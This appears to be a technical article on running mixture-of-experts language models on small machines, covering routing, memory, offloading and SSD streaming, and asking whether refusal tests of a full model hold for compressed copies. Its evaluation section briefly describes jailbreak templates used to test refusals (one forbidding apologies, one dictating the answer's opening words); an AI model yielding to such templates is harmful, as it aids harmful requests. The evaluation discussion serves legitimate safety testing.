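# Running mixture-of-experts models on small machines, and whether safety tests of the full model hold for compressed copies

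## How mixture-of-experts models work and why memory limits them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which run for each token (a word or piece of a word). A dense model, the older kind, uses all its weights for every token. Mixtral-8x7B, released in December 2023, was an early open-weight MoE model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. According to *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers*, a post from Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, the shift to MoE models sped up after DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. Most recent open-weight models have MoE layers.

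A mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of weights may use a few per cent of them for any one token. This reduces computation, but the machine still needs access to all the weights, and a home computer doesn't have enough fast memory to hold them. People get around this by keeping most weights in slower memory, storing them at lower precision, or using fewer experts. Whether the developer's safety tests still describe the resulting model depends on what the workaround changed.

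### One layer, step by step

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token alone. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of smaller ones and adds a router to choose among them. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) sets out the steps for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers and 32 experts in each:

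1. The layer normalises the token's vector, so that its overall size is standard.
2. The router multiplies the vector by a small learned matrix and adds a learned bias. The result is one score per expert, 32 numbers in all.
3. The router picks the four highest scores.
4. A softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) turns the four scores into positive weights that sum to one.
5. Each of the four experts processes the vector.
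6. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, adds the results together, and adds that sum to the token's running vector, which goes on to the next layer.

The other 28 experts do nothing for this token. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router does. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the whole layer as

y(x) = gₛ(x) · fₛ(x) + Σ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

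Here x is the token's vector, fₛ is the shared expert, and the sum runs over the k routed experts the router chose, each with output fᵢ and weight wᵢ. The factor gₛ is a gate on the shared expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the layer computes gₛ for each token as a number between 0 and 1, while in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it is always 1. In a model without shared experts, the shared-expert term is absent. The much larger Qwen3.5 also has such a gate, as shown in its code in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

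### Rescaled and unrescaled weights

Models differ in how they get from scores to weights, and the difference looks like bookkeeping until somebody changes k. Many routers apply the softmax to all the experts before choosing. The scores pᵢ of all the experts then sum to one, so the scores of the chosen few sum to less than one. Some models rescale them, dividing each chosen score by the total of the chosen scores, so that wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ and the weights sum to one again. The usual name for this is renormalisation. Other models leave the scores alone and set wᵢ = pᵢ. Potraghloo and colleagues call the sum of these unrescaled weights the gate mass. (The gpt-oss order, choosing first and applying the softmax to the chosen four, gives the same weights as a softmax over everything followed by rescaling.)

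Suppose the four chosen experts have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Without rescaling, these scores are the weights, and the gate mass is 0.65. With rescaling, the weights become 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. If we drop the weakest expert from the unrescaled model, the other three contribute the same amount as before, but the gate mass falls to 0.60, so the routed experts count for a little less in the layer's output. In the rescaled model, the remaining three weights rise to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 so that they still add up to 1.

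The rescaled version makes the output larger, even though the weights still sum to one. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026) explain why in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. If the experts' outputs have similar lengths and point in largely unrelated directions, the squared length of their weighted sum is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that sum rises from 0.337 to 0.389, which makes the output about 7% longer, because the outputs of fewer experts cancel each other less. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rescales its weights and normally runs eight experts, Kim and colleagues measured the variance of layer 24's output at 0.0022 with eight experts and 0.0042 with four. Later layers then receive vectors of a kind they were not trained on.

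Kim and colleagues describe rescaling as common in recent MoE models. Among the models that Potraghloo and colleagues tested, both kinds occur:

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Shared experts | Rescales weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 / 1.3 | 64 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 / 2.7 | 60 | 4 | 1 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 / 2.7 | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
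| Moonlight-16B | 16.0 / 2.9 | 64 | 6 | 2 | yes (to 2.446) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 / 4.2 | 32 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 / 3.4 | 128 | 8 | 0 | yes |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57.4 / 14.3 | 64 | 8 | 1 | no |

Moonlight is an oddity: it rescales its weights and then multiplies them by a constant, so that they sum to 2.446.

### Total and active parameters

The table gives two sizes for each model because they govern different costs. Total parameters are all the weights the model has, and they set how much memory it needs. Active parameters are the weights it uses for one token, and they set most of the work per token. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give approximations for both, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors:

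total ≈ l · d² · (4 + 3E/g)

active ≈ l · d² · (4 + 3k/g)

where l is the number of layers, d the length of the token's vector, E the number of experts per layer, k the number that run, and g the ratio of d to the inner width of one expert. The 4 stands for the attention matrices and the 3 for the three matrices inside each expert. The formulas differ only in E and k, so a designer can raise E almost freely without making each token more expensive to compute.

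Alibaba's Qwen team lists 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from February 2026. The model has 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and experts with an inner width of 1,024. Each layer has 512 routed experts and runs ten of them plus one shared expert for each token. One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,024 weights, or about 12.6 million. The model's 30,720 routed experts hold about 387 billion weights, 97% of the total. Each token passes through 600 routed experts and 60 shared ones, which together hold about 8.3 billion weights. Most of the other active weights are in attention and the token tables, which the model uses for every token.

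Memory follows by multiplication. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, a 4-bit number half a byte.

| Bits per weight | All weights | Weights used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 794 GB | 34 GB |
| 8 | 397 GB | 17 GB |
| 4 | 199 GB | 8.5 GB |
| 2 | 99 GB | 4.3 GB |

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen released the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format, with a separate 8-bit version. Everything lower in the table requires quantisation, which rounds the weights to store them in fewer bits. Real files are somewhat larger than their calculated sizes because they also hold scale factors for the rounded numbers and usually keep some layers at higher precision. For instance, the software company Pinggy estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 40 GB, compared with a calculated 35 GB.

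Older models show the same gap between the two columns. *CPU-GPU Orchestration for Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2024) gives the example of the largest Switch Transformer, a Google research model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, whose 3.2 TB of weights would fill forty data-centre GPUs of 80 GB each. According to Pipeline's *Edge AI*, Kimi K2, a more recent open model, needs 500 GB at 4 bits and uses 16 GB of that for a given token.

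The idle weights seem to improve the model, which is why developers do not simply build smaller ones. Liew and colleagues trained MoE models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and compared how well total and active parameter counts predicted the loss (the error in predicting text). Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation, while active parameters alone explained 64%. They add that the two counts are only proxies for real memory use and speed, which also depend on hardware and software. Still, the result fits what developers have been doing. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer and Kimi K2 has 384, according to *Tying the Loop* (2026).

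### Why the unused experts have to stay

A token needs only ten experts per layer, but keeping just those ten doesn't work because the next token needs a different ten. The router chooses experts separately in every layer, based on the token's current vector, which depends on the word and everything before it. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) note in *Mixture-of-Experts* that specialisation among experts emerges through training. Nobody assigns an expert to French or chemistry, so no one can tell in advance which experts a conversation won't use.

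There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten experts out of 512. If the router chose experts evenly and independently for each token, 100 tokens would use about 86% of the experts in a layer at least once, and 300 tokens would use more than 99%. Real routers choose less evenly, and consecutive tokens often share experts, so a program can benefit from keeping popular experts in fast memory. But the rarely used experts are still needed sometimes, so every expert has to be stored somewhere the machine can reach it.

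### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model works in two phases, which place different demands on memory. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the output at the last position gives the first token of the answer. In decode, the model runs another pass for each additional token. Apple tested models on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory and reported the phases separately, as the time to the first token after a 4,096-token prompt and the speed over the next 128 tokens. One of the models was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen MoE model at 4 bits per weight. Its weights take up about 15 GB at that precision, so they fit in memory, but at 16 bits they would take up about 60 GB, more than the machine has.

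During prefill, each layer processes thousands of tokens together, and collectively they use nearly all of its experts. The machine has to read almost the entire model at least once, but it does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it reads. During decode for a single user, each step reads only the active weights and does very little arithmetic with them, so most of the time is spent reading weights. Potraghloo and colleagues make the same point about GPUs serving a few requests at once, where the limit is how fast the GPU can read weights from its memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. When a server batches several requests, each step has to read every expert used by any token in the batch, and with a large batch that is again nearly all of them.

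The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at each step. This KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" that attention computes for each token, grows with the length of the text. Qwen3.5's cache grows slowly because only 15 of its 60 layers use full attention, while the other 45 use a form of attention whose memory does not grow. Each full-attention layer stores a key and a value for each of two heads, with 256 numbers in each, so the cache adds 15 × 2 × 2 × 256 = 15,360 numbers per token, or about 31 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. At the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the cache takes about 8 GB, which is small compared with the 199 GB of weights but a substantial part of a laptop's memory.

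### The memory tiers

Computers have several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds are smaller. The largest consumer graphics cards typically have 24 or 32 GB of their own memory, with a bandwidth (the amount that can be read per second) of roughly 1 to 2 TB/s. System RAM is larger but around ten times slower, and an SSD holds terabytes but is several times slower than RAM. In Apple's recent computers, the processor and graphics unit share one pool of "unified" memory instead of using separate ones.

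Since decode consists mostly of reading, dividing bandwidth by the weights per token gives a ceiling on speed. For Qwen3.5 at 4 bits, with 8.5 GB to read for each token:

| Where all the active weights lie | Peak bandwidth | Ceiling on decode speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unified memory of a top-end Mac | 1,200 GB/s | 141 tokens/s |
| System RAM (two channels of DDR5-5600) | 90 GB/s | 11 tokens/s |
| Fast internal SSD | 14 GB/s | 1.6 tokens/s |
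| External USB drive | 2 GB/s | 0.2 tokens/s |

The Mac figure comes from Pinggy and the drive figures come from users in *SSD Expert Streaming*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, so these figures are only indicative. The RAM figure is the standard's transfer rate multiplied by its width. Pinggy puts real performance at 60% to 80% of the peak.

An MoE model with a low active parameter count can generate text faster than a much smaller dense model. In *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*, the vendor EXO Labs reports that eight small Macs with a total of 512 GB of memory generated 5.37 tokens per second from DeepSeek V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. The same machines generated 3.89 tokens per second from a dense Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 0.88 from a dense model with 405 billion. All three models ran at 4-bit precision.

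The forum thread also cites a project that runs Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of RAM at more than 4.4 tokens per second. At 8.5 GB per token, reading all the active 4-bit weights from the drive would require at least 37 GB/s. The fastest SSD speed given in the thread is 17.5 GB/s, so the program cannot be reading all of them from the drive for each token. The speed alone doesn't show whether it keeps many of these weights in RAM, which would leave the model unchanged, or reads fewer or smaller weights than the full model uses, which would make it a different model.

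### What a safety evaluation measures

"Safety evaluation" covers several measurements that have little in common. Refusal tests give a model harmful requests and count how often it helps. Bias tests check for answers that rely on stereotypes or that change when only the group in the question changes. Truthfulness tests use questions that have a popular wrong answer. Deception tests give the model a reason to mislead, then compare what it tells the user with the information it was given or with its own written reasoning. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if it complied, such as break into a computer system or guide someone through work with a pathogen.

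Changing a model's weights may not move its scores for dangerous capability, refusal and truthfulness in the same direction. A copy that has lost some skill should do worse on tests of dangerous capability and so look safer, but the same damage might weaken its refusals. Truthfulness depends partly on knowledge. A good result on one kind of test is therefore poor evidence about the others, which matters because refusal is the easiest to test in bulk.

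Potraghloo and colleagues used a typical procedure for such tests. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, two public collections. In one request, a bar owner wants step-by-step help posting fake bad reviews of a rival. They gave the model each of the 472 requests plainly, and again inside two jailbreak templates, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing. One template forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other dictates the opening words of the answer. The model wrote up to 512 tokens in reply (1,536 for GPT-OSS, which reasons first), always choosing the most likely next token. Another model, Llama Guard 3 8B, acted as the judge and labelled each reply safe or harmful. The share labelled harmful is the harmful compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate.

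The unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE scored 46.6% (220 of 472 requests) under the template that forbids apologies. That rate depends on the template, the judge and the length of the reply as well as the model, and all four usually differ between papers. Because judges make mistakes, Potraghloo and colleagues also ran a second automatic judge and had two people label 587 of the replies without knowing which version of the model had written them; the two agreed on 97.3%. They also reran the unmodified models with the requests in a different order. The rate moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points (13 requests), because GPU arithmetic on batches is not exactly repeatable. A difference of that size or smaller between a compressed copy and the original therefore doesn't mean much.

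### The tested model and the one that runs

The full model here means the weights, precision and settings on which the developer ran its safety tests. Few people with a small machine run it. For Qwen3.5, they might instead download Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, a set of compressed copies from a company that specialises in them, or the 4-bit version that NVIDIA (2026) released the same week as the model, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. Unsloth remade all of its copies on 6 March 2026 with new calibration data and a new rounding algorithm, so two people who downloaded nominally the same file a few weeks apart may have different weights. Settings can change too. Running fewer experts per token takes one line of configuration in vLLM and in llama.cpp, a popular program for home machines.

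Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 has long tables of results on knowledge, mathematics, coding, agents and vision, but no results on refusal or social bias. SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published a formal technical report on the model either. Anyone who runs a compressed copy therefore has no public results from the developer on refusal or social bias, for either the full model or the copy.

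When a user runs different weights or settings from those the developer tested, the developer's result may not fully hold. The layer formula gives a first way to sort these changes by their effect. Moving an expert to slower memory should leave every term of the sum unchanged, provided the program still fetches and runs that expert. Rounding the weights slightly alters each fᵢ and can change which experts the router picks. Running fewer experts, or deleting some, removes terms from the sum.

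## Keeping experts in system memory or on an SSD

Offloading keeps some of a model's weights in system RAM or on an SSD instead of in the GPU's own memory. The experts are the obvious candidates because they contain most of the weights, 45.1 billion of 46.7 billion in Mixtral-8x7B. The other 1.6 billion, mostly attention, fit on a cheap graphics card and leave room for some of the experts.

*Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (Eliseev and Mazur, 2023) described an offloading method in the same month that Mixtral came out. With the weights also quantised, Mixtral ran at 2 to 3 tokens per second on an NVIDIA T4, an RTX 3060 and a laptop RTX 3080. The method mainly relies on caching experts on the GPU and guessing which experts the model will use next. Most later systems build on one or both of these techniques, and many also compute some experts on the CPU.

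### One token through an offloaded model

Suppose a model's experts all sit in system RAM, and the GPU has its own memory at the other end of a PCIe link (the standard connection between a graphics card and the rest of the computer). To generate one token, the program goes through these steps in every MoE layer:

1. The GPU runs attention and then the router, which picks k experts.
2. The program looks for each of them in the expert cache, the part of GPU memory reserved for experts.
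3. The GPU runs the experts that are there.
4. For each missing expert, the program has two options. It can copy the weights over the link and run the expert on the GPU, or it can send the token's vector to the CPU, which runs the expert where it lies and returns the result.
5. The GPU adds up the weighted outputs and starts the next layer.

A copied expert usually stays in the cache and displaces another one. The two options in step 4 move very different amounts of data. A Mixtral expert is 340 MB at 16 bits per weight, while a vector of 4,096 numbers is 8 KB.

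Whichever option the program takes, the layer's sum has the same terms as in the full model. (Some systems skip or replace missing experts to save time, which can change the model's answers.) Exact offloading adds delay because the next layer's router needs this layer's output. The model therefore has to wait for the last missing expert to finish in every layer, for every token.

### Estimating the time per token

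A rough estimate for decode has one term for each kind of memory:

time per token ≈ resident bytes / fast bandwidth + (1 − hit rate) × routed-expert bytes / slow bandwidth

The resident bytes are the weights the token uses from fast memory, including any experts already in the cache. The routed-expert bytes are the weights of all the routed experts the token uses, added up over all layers. The hit rate is the share of those bytes found in the cache, and the slow bandwidth is the speed of the PCIe link or the SSD.

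Suppose a token uses 2 GB of routed experts and the link to the GPU carries 25 GB/s. With an empty cache, copying the experts takes 80 ms, so the model can't generate more than 12.5 tokens per second. At a hit rate of 80%, only 0.4 GB has to cross the link, which takes 16 ms. Raising the hit rate to 90% halves that to 8 ms, but copying still takes longer than reading the experts from GPU memory, since a GPU that reads 1 TB/s can read all 2 GB in 2 ms.

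Song, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *PROMOE*, give measurements that we can check this against. They ran DeepSeek-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight with half its experts in system RAM. Each token used 2.67 GiB of expert weights, and 1.33 GiB of that had to cross the link. A separate test put the link's speed at 23.9 GB/s, so the formula predicts about 60 ms of copying. They measured 58.1 ms, out of 67.9 ms for the whole token. (They describe the link as PCIe 4.0 with eight lanes, but such a link can't carry much more than 16 GB/s, so it probably had sixteen.)

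The estimate is less reliable when the program does more than copy data. It leaves out the time to coordinate the processors and start each transfer, and any arithmetic that takes longer than reading the weights, so it is best treated as a lower limit on the time.

### Which experts to keep in the cache

When the cache is full, the program has to remove an expert to make room for a new one. Eliseev and Mazur gave each layer its own cache, which held two of Mixtral's eight experts on a 12 GB card and four on a 16 GB card. They removed the least recently used (LRU) expert. The usual alternative is to remove the least frequently used (LFU) expert.

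LFU works well if the model uses a few experts often throughout, and LRU works well if consecutive tokens tend to use the same experts. A model can have either pattern without the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether some experts stay more popular than others. Song and colleagues found that in two translation-style models from 2022 a small number of experts processed most of the tokens, while newer chat models spread tokens much more evenly. Developers train for this even spread because an expert that receives few tokens learns little. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) still found expert use uneven enough to suggest LFU as an improvement on LRU. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Efficient MoE Inference on Single GPU with Dynamic Expert Caching*, found that some unevenness remains in DeepSeek-V3 and is stronger in the deeper layers. A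 program can also combine the two rules. *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes HOBBIT, a system that weighs recency, frequency and the precision at which it stores each expert.

Eliseev and Mazur noticed that some Mixtral experts stay active for two to four tokens in a row. In *Efficient CPU-GPU Collaborative Inference for MoE-based LLMs on Memory-Limited Systems*, Huang, Lin and Lee (2025) counted how often at least one of a token's two experts in a layer had also served the previous token. They got 40% to 60%, depending on the layer. Two random picks of two experts out of eight overlap 46% of the time, so by this measure Mixtral reuses experts only a little more than it would by chance.

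Newer models with many small experts seem to have a stronger pattern. Yang, Fan and colleagues (*FreeToken*, 2026) recorded which experts two such models chose during mathematics, coding and email tasks. They then replayed the recordings to compare three ways of filling a cache of the same size. Their own program shares one LRU cache across all layers. KTransformers, another program for running MoE models at home, picks the experts for the GPU after processing the prompt, and llama.cpp fixes them when it loads the model.

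| Model | Share of experts that fit in the cache | Misses, LRU | Misses, chosen after the prompt | Misses, fixed at loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 16% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11% | 39% | 59% | 89% |

The fixed placement does no better than a random 37% of the experts, which would miss 63% of requests. LRU cuts the misses to about a quarter of that on the Qwen model and to less than half on the DeepSeek model. Yang and colleagues had a stake in this outcome, but the replay tests all three methods on the same requests with the same space, so the comparison of hit rates looks fair.

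### Guessing the next layer's experts

Even with a cache, some of the experts a model needs won't be in GPU memory, and the GPU sits idle while they load. With a dense model, the program can load the next layer while the current one runs, because the weights are used in a fixed order. With an MoE model, the next layer's experts aren't chosen until its router has run.

Eliseev and Mazur guess which experts the next layer will need by running its router early, on the vector that the current layer's router received. This works because each layer adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector changes slowly. Song and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 90% between neighbouring layers' vectors, where 100% would mean they point in the same direction. The program copies the one or two most likely experts into spare buffers while the current layer is running.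 If the guess is wrong, the program fetches the right expert afterwards, so the mistake wastes time on the link but doesn't change the answer.

The guess is more accurate in some models than others. Song and colleagues found that it picked the right experts only 66.9% of the time on Qwen2-57B-A14B, because its router reacts strongly to small changes in the vector. Guessing from the input token alone did worse, at 58.3%. So they trained small neural networks to predict the experts instead. In decode, the resulting system was on average 2.07 times as fast as the offloading in existing open-source programs. It was 1.34 times as fast as well-tuned caching without prediction, which is a better measure of what the prediction adds.

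*PreScope* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) schedules the loading of experts across two layers at a time. Experts predicted for the next layer use the same link as missing experts for the current one, so a program that always serves the current layer first may have no time left for prefetching. PreScope estimates the total time for both layers and delays the current layer slightly if this saves more time in the next. It also uses different predictors for the first, middle and last groups of layers, and runs some experts on the CPU. On machines with one ordinary GPU, Yu and colleagues report 141% more throughput than Klotski and 70.8% more than HybriMoE. The smaller figure is probably more relevant to somebody running a model alone, because Klotski gets its speed from processing large batches, while HybriMoE, like PreScope, divides experts between CPU and GPU.

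There is a limit to what any guess can achieve. Madan, Singhania and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating Experts Accelerates Inference for Mixture-of-Experts*, write the time that prefetching saves in each layer as

time saved = min(copying time, computing time)

because copying can only hide behind computing that takes place anyway. If the two take equally long, a perfect guess doubles the speed. But on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, copying took up 84% to 88% of the time per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B. That leaves 12% to 16% for computing, which is also the most that a perfect guess could save. Madan and colleagues measured savings of 5% to 14% across several models and machines, and part of the gain comes from running the guessed experts even when the guess is wrong, which can change the answer.

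This also explains why Song and colleagues saw a larger benefit. Their cache had already removed much of the copying, so the time spent on the remaining copies was closer to the time spent computing. Prefetching therefore helps more on a machine that can already hold a good part of the model than on one that can hold very little.

Zhang and colleagues' program predicts which experts each layer will need for the next token, rather than which ones the next layer will need for the current token. This gives it the whole of the current token's computation time to copy those experts to the GPU. On models as large as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, with a single consumer GPU, this made decoding up to 20.9% faster than their baseline. They report that other caching and prefetching methods gave almost no speedup at that size, or slowed the model down, because the GPU could hold so few of the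 experts.

### Running missing experts on the CPU

The CPU is much slower than the GPU at arithmetic, but a single token requires little arithmetic. Huang and colleagues timed both options for a Mixtral expert on a desktop with a 24-core Threadripper processor and an RTX 4090:

| Where the expert runs | Computing | Copying weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 0.25 ms | 28.0 ms |
| CPU, 2 threads | 25.5 ms | none |
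| CPU, 8 threads | 15.8 ms | none |
| CPU, 24 threads | 7.3 ms | none |

With all 24 cores, the CPU finishes in about a quarter of the time the GPU needs just to receive the weights. This comparison may overstate the CPU's advantage, because moving 340 MB in 28 ms is only 12 GB/s, and Yang and colleagues measured 25 GB/s on the same type of link. At that speed the copy would take about 14 ms, so the GPU would take about as long as the CPU with eight threads and still longer than the CPU with 24.

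When an expert isn't on the GPU, Huang and colleagues' program runs it on the CPU and copies it to the GPU in the background for later tokens. The program reached 4.8 tokens per second on Mixtral and 10.4 on Phi-3.5-MoE, whose experts are less than half the size of Mixtral's. An earlier system, Fiddler, also computed on the CPU, and the 2024 survey lists it as 8.2 times as fast as Eliseev and Mazur's program on Mixtral.

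Running every missing expert on the CPU leaves the link idle, though, and copying every one leaves the CPU idle. Yang and colleagues derive how to divide them. Let Bₚ be the speed of the link and Bₕ the speed at which the CPU can read and process experts from RAM. Copying also reads from RAM, so while the link is busy, the CPU has only Bₕ − Bₚ left. Suppose a layer is missing m experts of S bytes each, and the program copies q of them. Then

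copying time = qS / Bₚ

CPU time = (m − q)S / (Bₕ − Bₚ)

The layer waits for whichever takes longer, so the wait is shortest when both take the same time. This happens when q = m × Bₚ / Bₕ, and both then take mS / Bₕ. The CPU's higher speed therefore replaces the link's speed as the slow bandwidth in the time-per-token formula. In the example with 0.4 GB of missing experts, the wait falls from 16 ms at 25 GB/s to about 6 ms at 63 GB/s, the CPU speed that Yang and colleagues measured on their RTX 4090 machine.

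The best division depends heavily on the machine:

| Machine | Link (GB/s) | CPU (GB/s) | Share of missing experts to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, RTX 4060 | 11.8 | 47.5 | 25% |
| Server, RTX 4090 | 25.1 | 63.2 | 40% |
| Server, RTX 5090 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 68% |
| Desktop, RTX 5090 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 91% |

The laptop should leave most missing experts to the CPU. On the RTX 5090 desktop, the link transfers data nearly as fast as the CPU can read it, so it is best to copy almost all missing experts, which may also be reused for later tokens. FreeToken measures both speeds on the machine and always copies at least one expert to keep the cache up to date.

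On the RTX 5090 server, FreeToken generated 77 to 83 tokens per second from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 16 bits and 22 to 25 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. That is 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as the best of the other programs tested. On the RTX 3090 and 4090, it was 1.3 times as fast. Yang and colleagues rented servers for three of their test machines and limited them to a few CPU threads to imitate home computers, but they got similar results on the real desktop and laptop they tested. InfoQ's *FreeToken Unlocks Frontier MoE Inference on Consumer Hardware via Dynamic Co-Execution* reports that forum users have questioned whether the llama.cpp setups were well tuned and whether the formula for q accounts for the real delays between processors.

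Judging by the paper's own figures, the formula seems to leave out more than half of the time each token takes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 140 GB of experts and runs 6 of 256 in each layer, which comes to 3.3 GB per token. With 39% missing, 1.3 GB has to come from RAM, which takes 17 ms at 77 GB/s. But at 22 to 25 tokens per second, each token takes 40 to 45 ms. The rest of that time goes to other things, such as attention, work on the GPU and coordination across 43 layers.

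A machine with more memory channels can do more of the work on its CPUs. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, OSDI 2026) describes a system that combines two server CPUs with consumer graphics cards. It generates 21.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 in its original 8-bit format and 28 with a 4-bit version. Compression makes it about 30% faster, and a user who doesn't need the extra speed can run the weights as DeepSeek released them. Few people have such a machine at home, since the 8-bit weights alone take up about 670 GB.

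### Why prefill gains less

Sparse routing helps much less with the prompt. It still saves arithmetic, but the tokens of a long prompt together use nearly all the experts, so the program has to move almost the whole model.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this means moving about 140 GB, compared with 3.3 GB for one token in decode. Yang and colleagues estimate that the transfer adds roughly two seconds to every prefill on a computer with a PCIe 5.0 link, five seconds with PCIe 4.0, and ten or more on the narrower links common in laptops. A long prompt spreads this delay over many tokens, but a prompt of a few hundred tokens already uses most of the experts, so loading them can take nearly as long as it does for a prompt of several thousand.

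One advantage is that the program doesn't have to predict which experts to load. It will need nearly all of them, so it can start loading the whole next layer before that layer's router has run. FreeToken keeps two buffers on the GPU, each large enough for one layer's experts, and fills one while the GPU uses the other. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the RTX 5090 server, it processed 8,192 tokens in about 1.2 seconds, the time the link takes to transfer the model's 64.4 GB of experts once. With a single buffer, the speed fell by 19% for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and by 26% for one of about 16,000.

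Whether an expert runs faster on the CPU or the GPU also depends on how many tokens it processes. Yu and colleagues found that the CPU's time for an expert grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens, while the GPU's time and the copying time hardly change. Zhang and colleagues apply this to prefill by copying an expert to the GPU if the CPU would take longer than the copy and the GPU's computation together. Experts with many tokens therefore run on the GPU, and those with few stay on the CPU. Prefill was 2.64 times as fast as their baseline for a 400-token prompt and 8.68 times as fast for one of about 4,000 tokens.

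Wang and colleagues also stream the experts to the GPU during prefill. Their system processes 1,200 prompt tokens per second, enough to process a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. With two RTX 5090 cards, it processes 1,800 per second.

Prefill speed matters most for agents, programs in which a model calls tools over many steps. These programs often edit earlier text, for instance by deleting old tool outputs, and the model must then reprocess everything after the edit. In Yang and colleagues' agent tests, the longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds with FreeToken but reached 179 with Ollama (a popular program for running models at home), 232 with llama.cpp and 946 with KTransformers. One of the agent programs they used times out by default after 120 seconds without a response, so a setup that generates text at a comfortable speed can still fail at this kind of work.

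### Streaming experts from an SSD

If the experts don't fit in RAM either, the program can leave them on an SSD and read them when the router selects them. The steps are the same, with RAM as the cache and the drive as the slow memory. Many recent projects draw on *LLM in a flash*, a 2023 paper from Apple on running models larger than a device's memory. Its abstract proposes moving less data from the drive and reading it in larger continuous pieces (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*).

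That second idea suits experts well, since each is a block of several megabytes that the program always reads whole. The developer Dan Woods gave the Apple paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had it run 90 experiments to get Qwen3.5-397B-A17B working on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The resulting project, flash-moe, reached the 4.4 tokens per second that seemed too fast for the drive.

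fiveangle, in *Flashchat*, a derived version that keeps flash-moe's documentation, shows how it gets there. The weights outside the experts, 5.5 GB in all, stay in memory. The operating system uses about 35 GB of the remaining RAM to hold recently read files, and 71% of expert requests find their data there. Finally, the program runs four routed experts per layer instead of the ten that Qwen trained the model to use. At 6.75 MB per expert, that makes 1.6 GB per token over 60 layers, when ten would make about 4 GB.

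Part of flash-moe's speed therefore comes from changing the model. Its often-quoted top speed of 5.74 tokens per second comes from a version that also stores the experts at 2 bits per weight, and that version made errors in structured output that broke tool calling. The 4-bit version reaches 4.36 tokens per second. Willison notes that the quality tests are described in little detail.

*Flashchat* also lists the time for each step. In an earlier 4-bit version that ran at 3.9 tokens per second, each layer took 4.28 ms. Reading experts from the drive took 2.41 ms of that, more than any other step. If reading time grew in proportion to the number of experts, I estimate that running all ten would take about 8 ms per layer, or roughly 2 tokens per second. This gives a rough idea of how much of the speed comes from dropping experts.

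Prefetching didn't help on the MacBook, whose GPU and drive share one path to memory. Reading ahead in the background slowed the GPU by 73%, which cancelled the gain. Predictions of experts from earlier tokens were right only 25% of the time and made the program 18% slower. Alternating between GPU work and drive reads worked best.

In a later post, Willison (2026) collected two reports from other users who tried the same approach. One ran the same Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, a speed at which a 300-token answer takes more than eight minutes. The other ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory.

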